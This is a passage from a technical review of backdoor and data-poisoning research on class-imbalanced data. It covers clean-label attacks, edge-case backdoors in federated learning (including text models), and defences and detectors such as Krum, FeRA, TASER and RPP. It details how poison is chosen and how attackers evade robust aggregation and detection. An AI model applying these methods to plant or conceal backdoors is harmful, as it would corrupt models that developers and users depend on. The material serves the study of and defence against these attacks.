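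These margins are small because the older attacks were already working well. The results also show little of the predicted weakness on images from small source classes. When the target was a large class, WaNet succeeded on 93.4% of triggered images from other large classes and 95.7% of those from small ones. For IAB, the figures were 94.4% and 92.3%. A network that has learned the trigger from 500 images of one class apparently also responds to it in images from classes with only a few poisoned images in the training data.

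The evidence on augmentation is also mixed. With a large target class, mild distortion of the poisoned images raised the attack's success rate from 94.7% to 98.2%, but the strongest distortion lowered it to 92.8%. With a middle-sized target class, the strongest distortion worked best, with a success rate of 97.6%.

Class size made a large difference to clean-label attacks, which can use only images that already belong to the target class. Pang and colleagues tested two such attacks. The label-consistent attack makes images harder for a network to recognise and adds small checkerboards in the corners, while SIG overlays a pattern of stripes. In both cases, the attacker poisoned half of the target class, which was between 50 and about 180 images for the four smallest classes and 2,500 for the largest. The label-consistent attack's success rate fell from 86.7% for large target classes to 33.7%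 for small ones, and SIG's fell from 90.8% to 41.4%.

In the supplement to a 2026 version of the paper, Pang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a network pretrained on ImageNet. Against small target classes, the two clean-label attacks succeeded 0.5% and 3.6% of the time. On a long-tailed set of ten ImageNet classes, WaNet's success rate averaged 26.8% and the new method's averaged 98.6%. WaNet did best there on images from small classes, but the same network misclassified almost two thirds of the ordinary images from those classes. Some of WaNet's successes were therefore probably errors that would have happened anyway.

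### Why the two studies disagree

Only Lin and colleagues varied the degree of imbalance. Pang and colleagues compared attacks on datasets with a fixed imbalance ratio and tested none on a balanced dataset, so they inferred that imbalance hinders the attacks without measuring its effect.

The designs also differ in ways that would give opposite impressions even if both teams had measured the same thing. All of Lin and colleagues' poison comes from classes the network has learned poorly, and it is labelled as the class the network already tends to predict wrongly when it is uncertain. Random selection takes most of the poison from classes the network has learned well and assigns it to target classes of every size. At a poisoning rate of 10%, more than 30 times the rate in the table above, most dirty-label attacks succeed so often that class imbalance can raise their success rate only slightly.

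The better evidence therefore suggests that imbalance helps a data-only attacker with a small budget when the aim is to make a model classify examples from small classes as a large one. A supplier who has to keep labels correct is worse off if the target class is small, because there are few images to poison.

### What rebalancing does to poison

Developers who train on long-tailed data usually compensate for the imbalance by oversampling, which shows the network images from small classes more often, or by reweighting, which gives the losses on those images more weight. Both methods weight an image according to its label, and the attacker chooses the label of a poisoned image.

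Suppose the developer gives all ten classes of long-tailed CIFAR-10 equal total weight, and an attacker adds poisoned images under one label.

| Poisoned images added | Share of the training set | Share of training weight, labelled as smallest class | Share of training weight, labelled as largest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,240 | 9.1% | 9.6% | 2.0% |

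Rebalancing multiplies the weight of 50 poisoned images by about 12 if the attacker targets the smallest class and divides it by 4 if the attacker targets the largest. The advantage of targeting a small class shrinks as the attacker adds more poisoned images, because they enlarge the class and so reduce the weight of each image in it, including the genuine ones. With 1,240 poisoned images in the smallest class, its 50 genuine images carry only about 4% of the class's weight.

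Rebalancing can have an even larger effect on natural triggers. In the earlier example, a feature occurs in half the images of one class, and the attacker adds 100 images that show it. If that class is the smallest and the attacker labels the added images as the largest class, 80% of the images with the feature have the false label. After rebalancing, the 25 clean images weigh as much as about 2,500 images of the largest class, and the false label's share drops to about 4%. If instead the feature occurs in the largest class and the attacker uses the label of the smallest, rebalancing raises the share from about 4% to 57%. These figures assume an ideal learner. A real network learns less from 25 photographs shown a hundred times each than from 2,500 different photographs.

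A third method, logit adjustment, adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to the network's score for that class during training, then leaves this term out at test time. The network learns to give small classes higher scores to compensate for the term, which favours those classes once it is removed. In the ideal case, the adjustment divides the odds in favour of a large class over a small one by the ratio of their sizes. At an IR of 100, a triggered image that the network would have assigned to the largest class with 99% confidence becomes about equally likely to be assigned to the smallest, while 99.9% confidence in the largest class falls only to about 90%. The adjustment should therefore reduce the success of weak backdoors but not strong ones.

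Lin and colleagues' backdoors mostly survived logit adjustment. In their attacks on CIFAR-10 with the largest class as target, it lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 97.4% at an IR of 100 and from 99.7% to 94.3% at an IR of 200. At IRs of 2 and 10, it changed the rate by less than half a percentage point.

Pang and colleagues tried it with targets of different sizes. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 with an IR of 50.

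| Attack | Large target class, unadjusted | Large target class, adjusted | Small target class, unadjusted | Small target class, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAB | 93.5% | 74.8% | 93.9% | 97.5% |
| WaNet | 95.1% | 92.2% | 96.6% | 98.1% |
| Pang and colleagues' method | 96.7% | 96.2% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| SIG (clean-label) | 90.8% | 90.5% | 41.4% | 72.8% |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 86.7% | 85.7% | 33.7% | 31.2% |

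For the first two attacks and SIG, success fell for large targets and rose for small ones, as the arithmetic predicts. The drop for IAB came largely from small source classes, where success fell from 92.3% to 64.1%. SIG's success against small targets rose by 31 points, which offsets much of the disadvantage of having few images to poison. On CIFAR-100, where the IR was only 10, the success of every dirty-label attack changed by less than two points for both large and small targets.

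Logit adjustment also raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5 to 10 points, so developers have good reason to use it regardless of its effect on backdoors. It is an unreliable defence, however, because an attacker can respond by choosing a small target class.

### Choosing hard images within a class

If an attacker cannot change labels, the network may never learn the attacker's trigger, a problem that dirty-label attackers do not face. Given a photograph of an aeroplane labelled "aeroplane" with a trigger patch in the corner, the network can fit the label by recognising the aeroplane alone. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Wicked Oddities* that the network would rely more on the patch if the aeroplane were hard to recognise. The label-consistent attack creates such images artificially, whereas Nguyen and colleagues looked for them among the images the attacker already had.

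Nguyen and colleagues studied an attacker who supplies the images of one class and sees neither the other classes nor the victim's network. A collector who photographs plants that grow in only one region could be in this position. Without the other classes, the attacker can't train a copy of the victim's classifier to see which images it gets wrong. The researchers instead used a publicly available network, trained on other pictures, to turn each image into a list of features. They then selected the images whose features were farthest, on average, from those of their nearest neighbours in the class.

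The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 for three triggers. The target class has 5,000 images, so 500 poisoned images are 10% of the class and 1% of the training set.

| Trigger and choice of images | 250 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, random | 30.8% | 45.0% | 78.3% |
| Patch, most isolated | 86.2% | 91.7% | 98.8% |
| Blended picture, random | 28.9% | 37.6% | 44.3% |
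| Blended picture, most isolated | 44.6% | 52.9% | 66.5% |
| Stripes, random | 50.3% | 60.5% | 78.5% |
| Stripes, most isolated | 76.4% | 80.6% | 86.5% |

With the patch, 250 isolated images worked better than 1,000 random ones, and Nguyen and colleagues found no loss of clean accuracy. This is some of the clearest evidence that rare examples are more useful to an attacker. It does not support the mixture formula, though, since these attacks have no false labels to outnumber the true ones. Isolation helps here because the network has little besides the trigger to learn from.

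The advantage was much smaller on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes of unequal size. Poisoning a tenth of one class with the patch succeeded 5.8% of the time with random images and 10.9% with isolated ones. With the stripes, the rates were 48.1% and 57.1%. Traffic signs of one kind look much alike, so even the most isolated ones may be easy to recognise. The public network was also trained on ordinary photographs, so its features may not suit signs well. The target class held 3.8% of the images, more than the average class, so the result is weak evidence about small classes.

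Nguyen and colleagues also looked for hard images by training a stand-in classifier to tell the target class from unrelated pictures, then selecting the images with the highest loss. This worked well on CIFAR-10 but was less reliable on traffic signs. In one version, they also trained the classifier to tell the unrelated classes apart, and with some triggers and networks the selected images worked less well than randomly chosen ones.

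### Choosing images by their effect on training

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) also keeps the correct labels, but it leaves the trigger out of the training data. The attacker makes faint changes to images of the target class so that training on them moves the network's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on triggered, mislabelled images would. The trigger, a colourful patch, then activates the backdoor at test time.

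The attacker selects the images with the largest gradients, which would change the parameters most in a single training step. This requires a stand-in network trained on the whole dataset, so the attacker needs far more data than the attacker in *Wicked Oddities* does.

The attack makes a model mistake images from one chosen class for another. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 24.7% of the time with 50 poisoned images, 49.8% with 100, 72.5% with 250 and 85.3% with 500. With 500 poisoned images, accuracy on clean images fell from 92.3% to 92.2%. Souri and colleagues report that selecting which images to poison and retraining the stand-in model several times while preparing the poison together raised success by more than 250%. The contribution of selection alone can't be determined from that figure.

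Selecting images by gradient length is close to selecting them by difficulty. In the last layer of a standard classifier, an image's gradient length is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, multiplied by the length of the image's feature vector. An image that the stand-in model classifies confidently and correctly therefore has almost no gradient there, however unusual it looks.

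### When typical images work better

With false labels, the best choice of images can be the opposite. In *Diversity Matters*, the attacker relabels only 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and adds a patch to each. The method divides all images outside the target class into 20 clusters of similar pictures and poisons the one nearest the centre of each cluster, so that the poison consists of typical images from every part of the data. Mean success rates over five runs were:

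| How the 20 images were chosen | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Typical image from each cluster | 98.3% |
| Images whose labels a network repeatedly learns and forgets | 86.1% |
| At random | 81.2% |
| So that no image is far from a chosen one | about 51% |

The last method has to cover the remotest images as well as the common ones, so many of the few images it selects can come from sparse regions. It did far worse than random selection, and its results varied widely between runs. Images that a network keeps forgetting, which are hard by definition, worked slightly better than random ones but much worse than typical ones.

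Choosing a random image from each of the same clusters, instead of the one nearest the centre, lowered success by 7.4 points. Choosing random images while keeping the same number from each original class lowered it by 11.0 points. Both typicality and variety therefore seem to matter.

This need not conflict with the results of Nguyen and colleagues. A dog labelled "aeroplane" is already hard to fit without the trigger, so choosing an odd-looking dog adds little. With only 20 examples, it is more pressing to teach the network that the trigger overrides all other features, and odd images represent few of the inputs on which the attacker will later use it. When the labels are correct, the network can fit ordinary images without the trigger, so only unusual images lead it to use the trigger.

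The same reasoning suggests that the advantage Lin and colleagues found in poisoning small classes depends on which images the attacker wants misclassified. All the images they wanted misclassified came from small classes, so poisoning those classes also covered the attacker's future inputs. Poison taken only from small classes would cover images from large classes badly.

### Hard and rare images

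Hard examples and rare examples only partly overlap, though researchers often treat them as the same. Nguyen and colleagues compared their isolation score for the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10 with a standard measure of difficulty, the distance between a network's predicted probabilities and the correct label. The correlation was 0.504, so isolation accounts for about a quarter of the variation in difficulty.

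An image can be hard to classify without being rare. For example, many photographs show a small dark shape against the sky that could be a bird or an aeroplane, and each has many close neighbours. Mislabelled images are hard whether or not they are rare. A rare image may also be easy, such as an aeroplane with a unique livery but an ordinary outline. Memorisation scores also mix difficulty and rarity.

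Nguyen and colleagues poisoned aeroplane images from successive levels of difficulty and found that attack success rose with difficulty. When they ranked the images by isolation instead, success rose with isolation. Difficulty and isolation are correlated, so these results do not show which property matters. Separating them would require comparing the effects of poisoning images that are isolated but easy with those of poisoning images that are hard but have many neighbours.

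### Poisoning a group without a trigger

An attacker can also target a group of similar inputs without using a trigger. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski et al., 2021) describes an attack that picks a group, such as people who share certain recorded characteristics or a cluster of images with similar features, and adds examples from it with false labels to the training data. The trained model then makes mistakes on unaltered inputs from the group, while its accuracy on other inputs hardly changes.

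This kind of attack needs the fewest false labels when the group is small. If 50,000 training examples fall into 1,000 groups, at least one group has 50 examples or fewer, and 51 false labels are enough to outnumber the true ones in it. Jagielski and colleagues prove that no defence can rule out such attacks, assuming the learner bases its predictions for each group on the training examples within it.

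Real networks also learn from neighbouring groups, so a group's vulnerability doesn't depend only on its size. If a small group closely resembles a large one with the same correct label, the network can infer that label from the large group and may resist the false labels. An isolated small group lacks this protection. Isolation therefore helps this attacker for the reason given by the mixture formula, which is different from the reason it helps a clean-label attacker.

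An attacker gains less by targeting a small group because it contains fewer people or images, but the damage is harder to find. If the group makes up 0.1% of the data, a test set of 10,000 examples contains about ten of its members, and a developer would have to know which ten to check.

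## Simulations of joint training with edge-case examples

False labels on a small group do the most damage when the training data contain no correctly labelled examples of that group. Federated learning is convenient for testing this because each participant's data stay separate and a researcher can decide who holds which rare examples. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, whose theorems on edge-case backdoors were discussed earlier, ran the main experiments. They argued that attackers who change only their own data can succeed in federated learning if they choose rare enough examples, although previous studies had found that such attackers achieve little.

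### How averaging dilutes poison

The server picks a few participants for each round and averages the changes they make to the model, so that

new model = old model + sum of (nᵢ/n) × (participant i's model − old model),

where nᵢ is the number of training examples that participant i holds and n is the total for everyone in that round.

Late in training, honest participants hardly change the model, because it already fits their data. If one of ten equally weighted participants is malicious, the shared model moves about a tenth of the way towards the attacker's model. Suppose the attacker returns every ten rounds and covers a tenth of the remaining distance each time. After 22 attacks, the shared model would be about 90% of the way there. But if the honest rounds between attacks undid half of the attacker's total progress, the model would never get more than about 18% of the way. Real networks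 don't move in straight lines, but the attacker's chances still depend on how much honest training undoes.

Training by honest participants undoes much of the attack if they hold similar examples with correct labels. If they don't, their training is unlikely to change the model's answers on the attacker's examples much, so the attacker's small changes can accumulate.

The formula also gives more influence to participants with more data. An attacker with 750 examples, alongside nine honest participants with 250 each, has a weight of 25%, compared with 10% under equal weights. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in federated learning, uses equal weights so that attackers can't gain influence by exaggerating the size of their datasets. It found that studies differ in how they weight participants, which makes their results harder to compare.

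### Defining and measuring an edge case

Wang and colleagues' definition requires P(x) ≤ p for every input x in an edge-case set, where P is the distribution of ordinary inputs and p is small but above zero. Edge cases are real inputs that ordinary users may submit, so the backdoor can harm people without further action by the attacker.

Nobody knows P for photographs, so the attacker has to estimate it. Wang and colleagues pass ordinary images through a trained network and record the features in its second-to-last layer. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to those features, one for each class, and use it to calculate the density at a new image's features. The attacker can then discard candidates whose density is too high to count as edge cases.

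In the digit-recognition task, digits from Swedish church records, written by priests in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, had much lower estimated densities than digits from the standard MNIST test set. For the other tasks, the main evidence that the edge-case examples are rare is their absence from the original datasets, which can't distinguish a small probability from zero. Some of the church-record digits may also lie outside the distribution used to define edge cases, although people can still read them.

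### Five simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues divided existing datasets among simulated participants and gave the attacker a separate collection of rare examples with false labels.

| Task | Rare examples | False label | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify CIFAR-10 photographs | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" | 200 |
| Classify handwritten digits | sevens from Swedish church records | "1" | 3,383 |
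| Classify ImageNet photographs | people in traditional Cretan costume | an unrelated class | 1,000 |
| Judge whether tweets are positive | praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | negative | 1,948 |
| Predict the next word in Reddit posts | sentences about Athens | an unflattering word | 80,000 |

The collections were small. For the first task, the researchers found 245 photographs of Southwest planes, kept 49 for testing, and made three rotated copies of every photograph. For the tweets, they used 200 examples for training and 120 for testing. In the Reddit task, they tested the model on the same sentences the attacker had trained on, so success there may partly reflect memorised wording.

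The simulations began with models that had already learned their tasks fairly well, such as a CIFAR-10 classifier with 77.7% accuracy. A data-only attacker then followed the same training procedure as everyone else, using a mixture of rare and ordinary examples. With too few rare examples, the attack was weak. Using only rare examples also weakened it on CIFAR-10, although in a follow-up test this worked slightly better than a mixture. Ordinary examples help the attacker by keeping the returned model closer to those of honest participants. Wang and colleagues say the attack works well when rare examples make up more than half of the attacker's data, although in their digit task the share was less than half, with 66 rare images and 100 ordinary ones.

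In the reported simulations, attackers succeeded across the five tasks when they made up 0.5–1% of participants. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, their share ranged from 0.5% to 5%, and the server chose participants at random. Smaller shares slowed the attack, but the backdoor still formed if training continued long enough.

Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who control their own local training. These attackers keep the altered model within a set distance of the shared one and, in some versions, enlarge their update before sending it.

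### When honest participants hold the same rare examples

To test whether the attack depends on rarity, Wang and colleagues gave honest participants none, half or 90% of the rare examples, correctly labelled. In all five tasks, the backdoor weakened as that share grew, but it was still fairly strong when honest participants held half of the examples.

The Reddit experiment helps explain why an even split was not enough. The attacker held 100 copies of an unflattering sentence about Athens and took part once every ten rounds. The "half" setting distributed 40,000 copies of a favourable version among the 80,000 participants. With ten participants in each round, honest participants would train on about 50 favourable copies for every 100 unflattering ones, so an ideal learner would still give the unflattering word a probability of about two thirds. The "90%" setting distributed 72,000 favourable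 copies, which makes the two versions almost equally common. The model would have needed several times as many favourable sentences to learn that the attacker's word was unlikely.

In the image tasks, however, the researchers split a fixed collection, so an attacker who gave up 90% of the planes had only a tenth as many false examples. This smaller supply may have caused some of the decline, since they had already found that too few rare examples make the attack weak. A better test would have kept the attacker's collection constant and added new, correctly labelled photographs.

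Correctly labelled rare examples would also be hard to use as a planned defence, because the attacker chooses which unusual thing to mislabel and the server can't see participants' data. If a developer collected more photographs of Southwest planes, the attacker could choose another airline.

### Five defences

Norm clipping limits how far any one participant can move the model with a single update. If an update's norm is above a set threshold, the server scales the update down to that threshold. This keeps an attacker from gaining influence by enlarging an update, but the attacker can still make many small changes over many rounds.

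Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours among the other updates, and uses only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. For example, with ten participants and a setting that tolerates one attacker, it averages nine updates.

Another defence replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. A distant update affects this point no more than a nearby one, so a single extreme update has limited influence.

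The table shows how these defences performed against data-only attackers who took part in one round in ten.

| Defence | Southwest planes labelled "truck" | Praise labelled "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | attack succeeded | attack succeeded |
| Geometric median | attack succeeded | attack succeeded |
| Krum | stopped | stopped |
| Multi-Krum | stopped | attack succeeded |

Clipping and the geometric median slowed but did not prevent the attack on the image classifier. Krum stopped both attacks because training on poisoned data moved the attacker's model unusually far from the shared one. In the tweet task, the distance was large enough for Krum, but not Multi-Krum, to reject the update.

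The remaining defence adds a little random noise to the shared model after averaging. Enough noise stopped the data-only attack on the image classifier, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

Attackers who controlled their local training got past all the defences after careful tuning. Krum sometimes made their attacks stronger because, when it selects an attacker's update, it uses that update alone for the round instead of averaging it with honest ones.

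### The cost to honest participants with rare data

Krum doesn't distinguish malicious updates from honest ones that are unusual. Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest photographs between the attacker and ten honest participants, who had the correct labels. During training, Krum never accepted an update from the attacker or from any of the ten honest participants. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted updates from the honest ten, but only when several of them took part in the same round.

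Correctly labelled planes weaken the backdoor only if the server uses the updates from the people who have them. Krum excludes those updates, so if an attacker's update gets through, no correctly labelled planes counteract it.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 participants and gave one of them 588 additional, correctly labelled photographs of WOW Airlines planes. They measured fairness by dividing the lowest accuracy on any participant's data by the highest, so 1 means the model is equally accurate for everyone. The Krum defence blocked the backdoor, but it also rejected the participant with the WOW planes, which the model then classified poorly. Without a defence, the fairness ratio was higher, but the backdoor succeeded.

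The comparison overstates how much rarity contributed. An even split gives each participant about 556 images, so the WOW photographs more than doubled one participant's dataset. Wang and colleagues separately found that participants with more data tend to send back models further from the shared one. Krum may therefore have rejected this participant partly because it had more data. Giving another participant 588 extra photographs of ordinary planes would have separated the effect of rarity from that of dataset size.

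Increasing the noise also lowered accuracy on the whole test set and on ordinary CIFAR-10 planes, but accuracy fell further on correctly labeled Southwest planes. This makes sense if the model learns the livery from relatively few examples, since small changes to the parameters could then erase what it has learned.

### Newer defences

In *Defending the Edge*, Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) tested an edge-case attack against six existing defences and a new one, FeRA. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 simulated participants, 10% of whom were malicious. Ten participants took part in each round. The attack began after 2,000 rounds of clean training and lasted 100 rounds.

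| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy during the attack | Clean accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 88.1% | 88.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 84.3% | 75.9% | 87.1% |
| FoolsGold | 74.1% | 81.3% | 86.5% |
| DeepSight | 46.9% | 81.9% | 85.9% |
| FLAME | 13.8% | 84.6% | 87.9% |
| FLTrust | 9.7% | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| RLR | 2.8% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| FeRA | 0.9% | 87.6% | 88.4% |

FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose updates have been similar over time. DeepSight and FLAME group similar models or updates to identify suspicious ones, and FLAME also adds noise. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset. RLR changes the step size for individual parameters to disrupt those a backdoor alters, but it lowered clean accuracy by about nine points even without an attack.

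To detect backdoored updates, FeRA has the server run each returned model on 64 images of its own and measure how the model's features differ from those of the shared model. Obioma and colleagues observed that these differences vary less for backdoored models than for models from honest participants. FeRA flags a participant if this variation is low and their model points in a different direction from the shared one but closely resembles another participant's. A separate check flags unusually large changes. The server multiplies flagged updates by 0.1 instead of discarding them.

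FeRA may often flag honest participants too. Its standard settings select the lower half on each of the first two measures and the top 40% on the third. If the measures were unrelated, about 10% of honest participants would meet all three conditions by chance. FeRA keeps a tenth of each flagged update, which limits the harm, but a flagged participant with rare data would still lose most of their influence in that round.

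Obioma and colleagues varied how unevenly classes were spread across participants, and the edge-case attack succeeded against FeRA between 0.6% and 4.8% of the time. An attacker who used an artificial trigger and adapted the updates to evade FeRA reached 10.9% on CIFAR-10, so an edge-case attacker might also do better by adapting.

Multi-Krum failed here, although it worked against mislabelled planes in the earlier study. Obioma and colleagues let attackers fully control their local models and allowed up to four of the ten participants in a round to be attackers. Several attackers with the same goal may send similar updates, which makes each update look less isolated. The result is therefore a better guide to coordinated attackers than to one person with poisoned data.

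In *TASER*, Huang and Yang (2026) tested the data-only attack in a simulated swarm of drones that exchange updates with their neighbours instead of a server. Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median were largely ineffective on CIFAR-10 and handwritten characters, and sometimes did worse than no defence. Weak noise gave almost no protection. Two newer methods, which compare updates by several measures or by their frequencies, did better, but they sometimes accepted malicious updates, after which the backdoor suddenly returned.

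TASER filters the updates that drones share, without trying to identify attackers. Each drone writes its update as a long list of numbers and breaks it down into waves of different frequencies. It scores each frequency by its strength and by how consistent its direction is across batches of local data. The drone then requests only the highest-scoring frequencies from its neighbours, typically the top 10–20%, and rebuilds an update from what it receives. Huang and Yang report attack success below 20% on both datasets, with about a 5% loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and almost none on the handwritten characters.

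It isn't obvious why these frequencies would separate a backdoor from the ordinary task, since reordering the neurons in a layer can change the frequencies without changing the network's behaviour. Huang and Yang also illustrated the pattern with attackers who deliberately imitated honest updates, not with the data-only attack. The method may work mainly by discarding most of each update, in which case it could also remove what honest participants have learned from rare examples. Average clean accuracy can't show whether TASER or FeRA does this, because the ordinary test set contains few such examples.

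### How often an attacker takes part

The number of attackers per round varies widely between these simulations.

| Study | Participants per round | Malicious participants | Average attackers per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 defence tests | 10 | one every ten rounds | 0.1 |
| Obioma and colleagues | 10 | 10% of all participants | 1 |
| Huang and Yang | 10 | 20% of all participants | 2 |

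Huang and Yang's attackers appeared 20 times as often as the single attacker in the earlier tests, although each poisoned only 30% of its data. The higher frequency could explain much of the disagreement about Krum. *Beyond Corner Patches* notes that the guarantees for robust averaging rules apply only when the number of malicious participants is bounded.

Even having one attacker selected every ten rounds, on average, may require many compromised devices. If the server picks ten participants per round at random, 1% of all participants must be malicious, which would be 800 of the 80,000 in the Reddit simulation. The appendix of the 2020 paper gives ten participants per round for this task, but the main text gives 100, which would reduce the number of malicious participants needed to 80.

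Many studies avoid this problem by letting attackers take part on a fixed schedule. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate how unlikely some of these schedules are in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. If the server selects 10% of participants at random each round, a given attacker has a 0.001% chance of taking part in five rounds in a row. For at least four of the ten participants selected to be attackers in nearly every round, roughly 70 of 100 participants would have to be malicious.

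Simulations often leave out practical problems. Phones differ in speed, so some complete less training than others, and some lose their connection before returning an update. An attacker who needs extra computation may miss the deadline, whereas one who only poisons data can train at the normal speed.

Chen and colleagues simulated joint training among 100 participants with these differences, using random selection, plain averaging and no defence. They varied the share of malicious participants from 1% to 10% and averaged attack success over the last tenth of training, because a backdoor can work in one round and fail in the next. Several attacks that had looked strong under ideal conditions became unreliable. The edge-case attack remained consistently effective on Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records with 100 classes, and did little harm to ordinary accuracy. Three other attacks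 had much lower success rates on the same data.

This supports the idea that honest training erases backdoors on rare inputs more slowly. However, Chen and colleagues do not describe the rare records or the false labels they used. Rarity may also mean something quite different in a table with 6,170 yes-or-no entries than in photographs. Their study shows that random selection and unreliable devices don't necessarily defeat an edge-case attack, but it can't show how much of the advantage came from low density.

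None of these experiments attacked a working service. Chen and colleagues examined 14 federated learning platforms and simulators and found that only three listed a defence against poisoning, and all three included Krum. Several platforms also offer secure aggregation, which lets the server compute the average without seeing any individual update. This protects participants' privacy but prevents the server from using Krum or any other method that needs to inspect individual updates.

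## Tests of poison detectors on imbalanced data

Unlike a federated server, a developer who holds the whole training set can search it for poison. Many automatic detectors exist, but researchers have mostly tested them on balanced data. Lin and colleagues, who found that imbalance can help an attacker, also ran 12 existing detectors on imbalanced data and proposed a new one. The main figures are the detection rate, the share of poisoned images a detector flags, and the false positive rate, the share of clean images it flags by mistake.

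### What detectors look for

Most detectors start by training a network on the suspicious data, poison included, and then look for images that the network handles oddly.

Activation clustering examines each class separately. It records the activations in the network's last hidden layer for every image with a given label, splits them into two clusters and flags the smaller one, on the assumption that mislabelled images with a trigger will group together. But if the largest class has 5,000 genuine images and 16 poisoned ones, the split will probably be among the genuine images, such as between light and dark backgrounds. In a class of 50, three unusual but genuine photographs can form the smaller cluster.

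SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. The model keeps predicting the target class for images with a strong trigger, while its predictions for clean images tend to change. When the training data is imbalanced, the model is biased toward the largest class, so its predictions for many clean images also stay the same. A single cut-off for all classes then flags these images as poisoned too.

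Other methods try to separate the poison during training. Confusion training adds clean images with random labels, which stop the network from learning the ordinary task but not the link between trigger and label. Any image whose label the network still learns is suspect. But if one class dominates, the network can get most of that class right by predicting it every time, so its clean images can look suspect too. ASSET trains the network in opposite directions on trusted and suspicious images. The effects roughly cancel for clean images but not for poisoned ones, which makes the poison easier to detect.

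Some detectors examine the finished model instead of the data. For each class, *MM-BD* (2022) searches for the artificial input that gives that class the largest lead over the runner-up. It reports a backdoor if one class's lead is very different from the others. The paper also tests the method on clean models trained on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images in each of nine classes and a varying number of truck images. The method handled moderate imbalance, but under severe imbalance it reported backdoors that did not exist, because the models had become overconfident about trucks.

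*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) states that the same problem arises whenever a class is naturally easy to recognise. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) presents a detector whose results did not change with imbalance. However, the paper describes training with one class more than twice the size of the others as impractical, so its test provides little evidence about the detector's performance at an IR of 100.

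### Twelve detectors from mild to severe imbalance

Lin and colleagues first tested three detectors against a BadNets patch on handwritten digits with step imbalance. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false positive rate, in percent.

| Detector | IR 2 | IR 10 | IR 100 | IR 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 61.8 / 10.4 | 57.2 / 8.9 | 31.5 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| ASSET | 88.1 / 38.0 | 97.5 / 53.1 | 33.3 / 52.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
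| SCALE-UP | 98.9 / 17.5 | 100 / 56.8 | 100 / 84.3 | 0.1 / 0.2 |

At an imbalance ratio of 100, SCALE-UP flagged almost every sample, including all the poisoned ones, but at 200 it flagged almost none. Bias toward the largest class explains the rise in false positives but not the sudden drop in flagged samples, which Lin and colleagues don't explain separately.

Their explanation for ASSET is also incomplete. They say that many training batches contain little or no poison, so the method has nothing to separate. But the average amount of poison in a batch depends on the poisoning rate, not on class sizes. Their explanation therefore accounts for poor results at low poisoning rates, but not for why results get worse as the IR rises.

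The poison also makes up less of its class as the IR rises. If it stayed at the 0.3% rate used in the earlier tests on these digits, it would fall from 1.6% of the largest class at an IR of 2 to 0.3%, or 18 images, at an IR of 200. Activation clustering might do just as badly on a balanced set with 18 poisoned images in one class, but Lin and colleagues did not test this. The truck results in *MM-BD* are better evidence that imbalance itself causes problems, though only for that detector.

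The larger comparison used CIFAR-10, ten kinds of attack and all 12 detectors. Every attack had to succeed more than 90% of the time before cleaning. The table shows seven of the detectors and the new one, RPP, against a BadNets patch and against ISSBA (called SSBA earlier), which adds faint coded noise. TED tracks how an image's activations change from layer to layer. IBD-PSC resembles SCALE-UP but scales the network's parameters instead of the pixels.

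| Detector | BadNets, IR 2 | BadNets, IR 100 | ISSBA, IR 2 | ISSBA, IR 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 56.1 / 16.1 | 39.2 / 0.4 | 44.1 / 9.6 | 30.0 / 7.9 |
| ASSET | 53.3 / 31.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 80.4 / 15.6 | 10.1 / 6.4 |
| Confusion training | 75.1 / 12.6 | 0.0 / 14.0 | 91.6 / 18.3 | 6.1 / 7.3 |
| STRIP | 90.2 / 18.9 | 49.5 / 22.4 | 40.2 / 22.8 | 18.2 / 20.6 |
| SCALE-UP | 95.8 / 44.0 | 90.7 / 45.3 | 90.6 / 29.8 | 63.7 / 32.9 |
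| TED | 96.2 / 4.8 | 76.9 / 9.3 | 90.3 / 18.4 | 60.7 / 20.1 |
| IBD-PSC | 95.3 / 6.8 | 85.4 / 12.0 | 90.3 / 13.6 | 58.8 / 19.5 |
| RPP | 96.7 / 3.2 | 100 / 9.2 | 89.0 / 10.9 | 52.2 / 11.1 |

The methods that separate poison during training degraded most. Those that test images one at a time, including RPP, degraded less. Averaged over the ten attacks, RPP's detection rate fell from 95% on balanced data to 71% at an IR of 100 and 59% at 200. IBD-PSC's fell from 91% to 63% and 43%, with more false positives. RPP therefore performed best under imbalance, but at an IR of 200 it still detected less than 60% of the poison in seven of the ten attacks.

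The comparison somewhat favours RPP. Lin and colleagues chose its noise level for each dataset and gave it trusted clean images, while they ran the other detectors with the settings recommended in the original papers, without adjusting them for imbalance.

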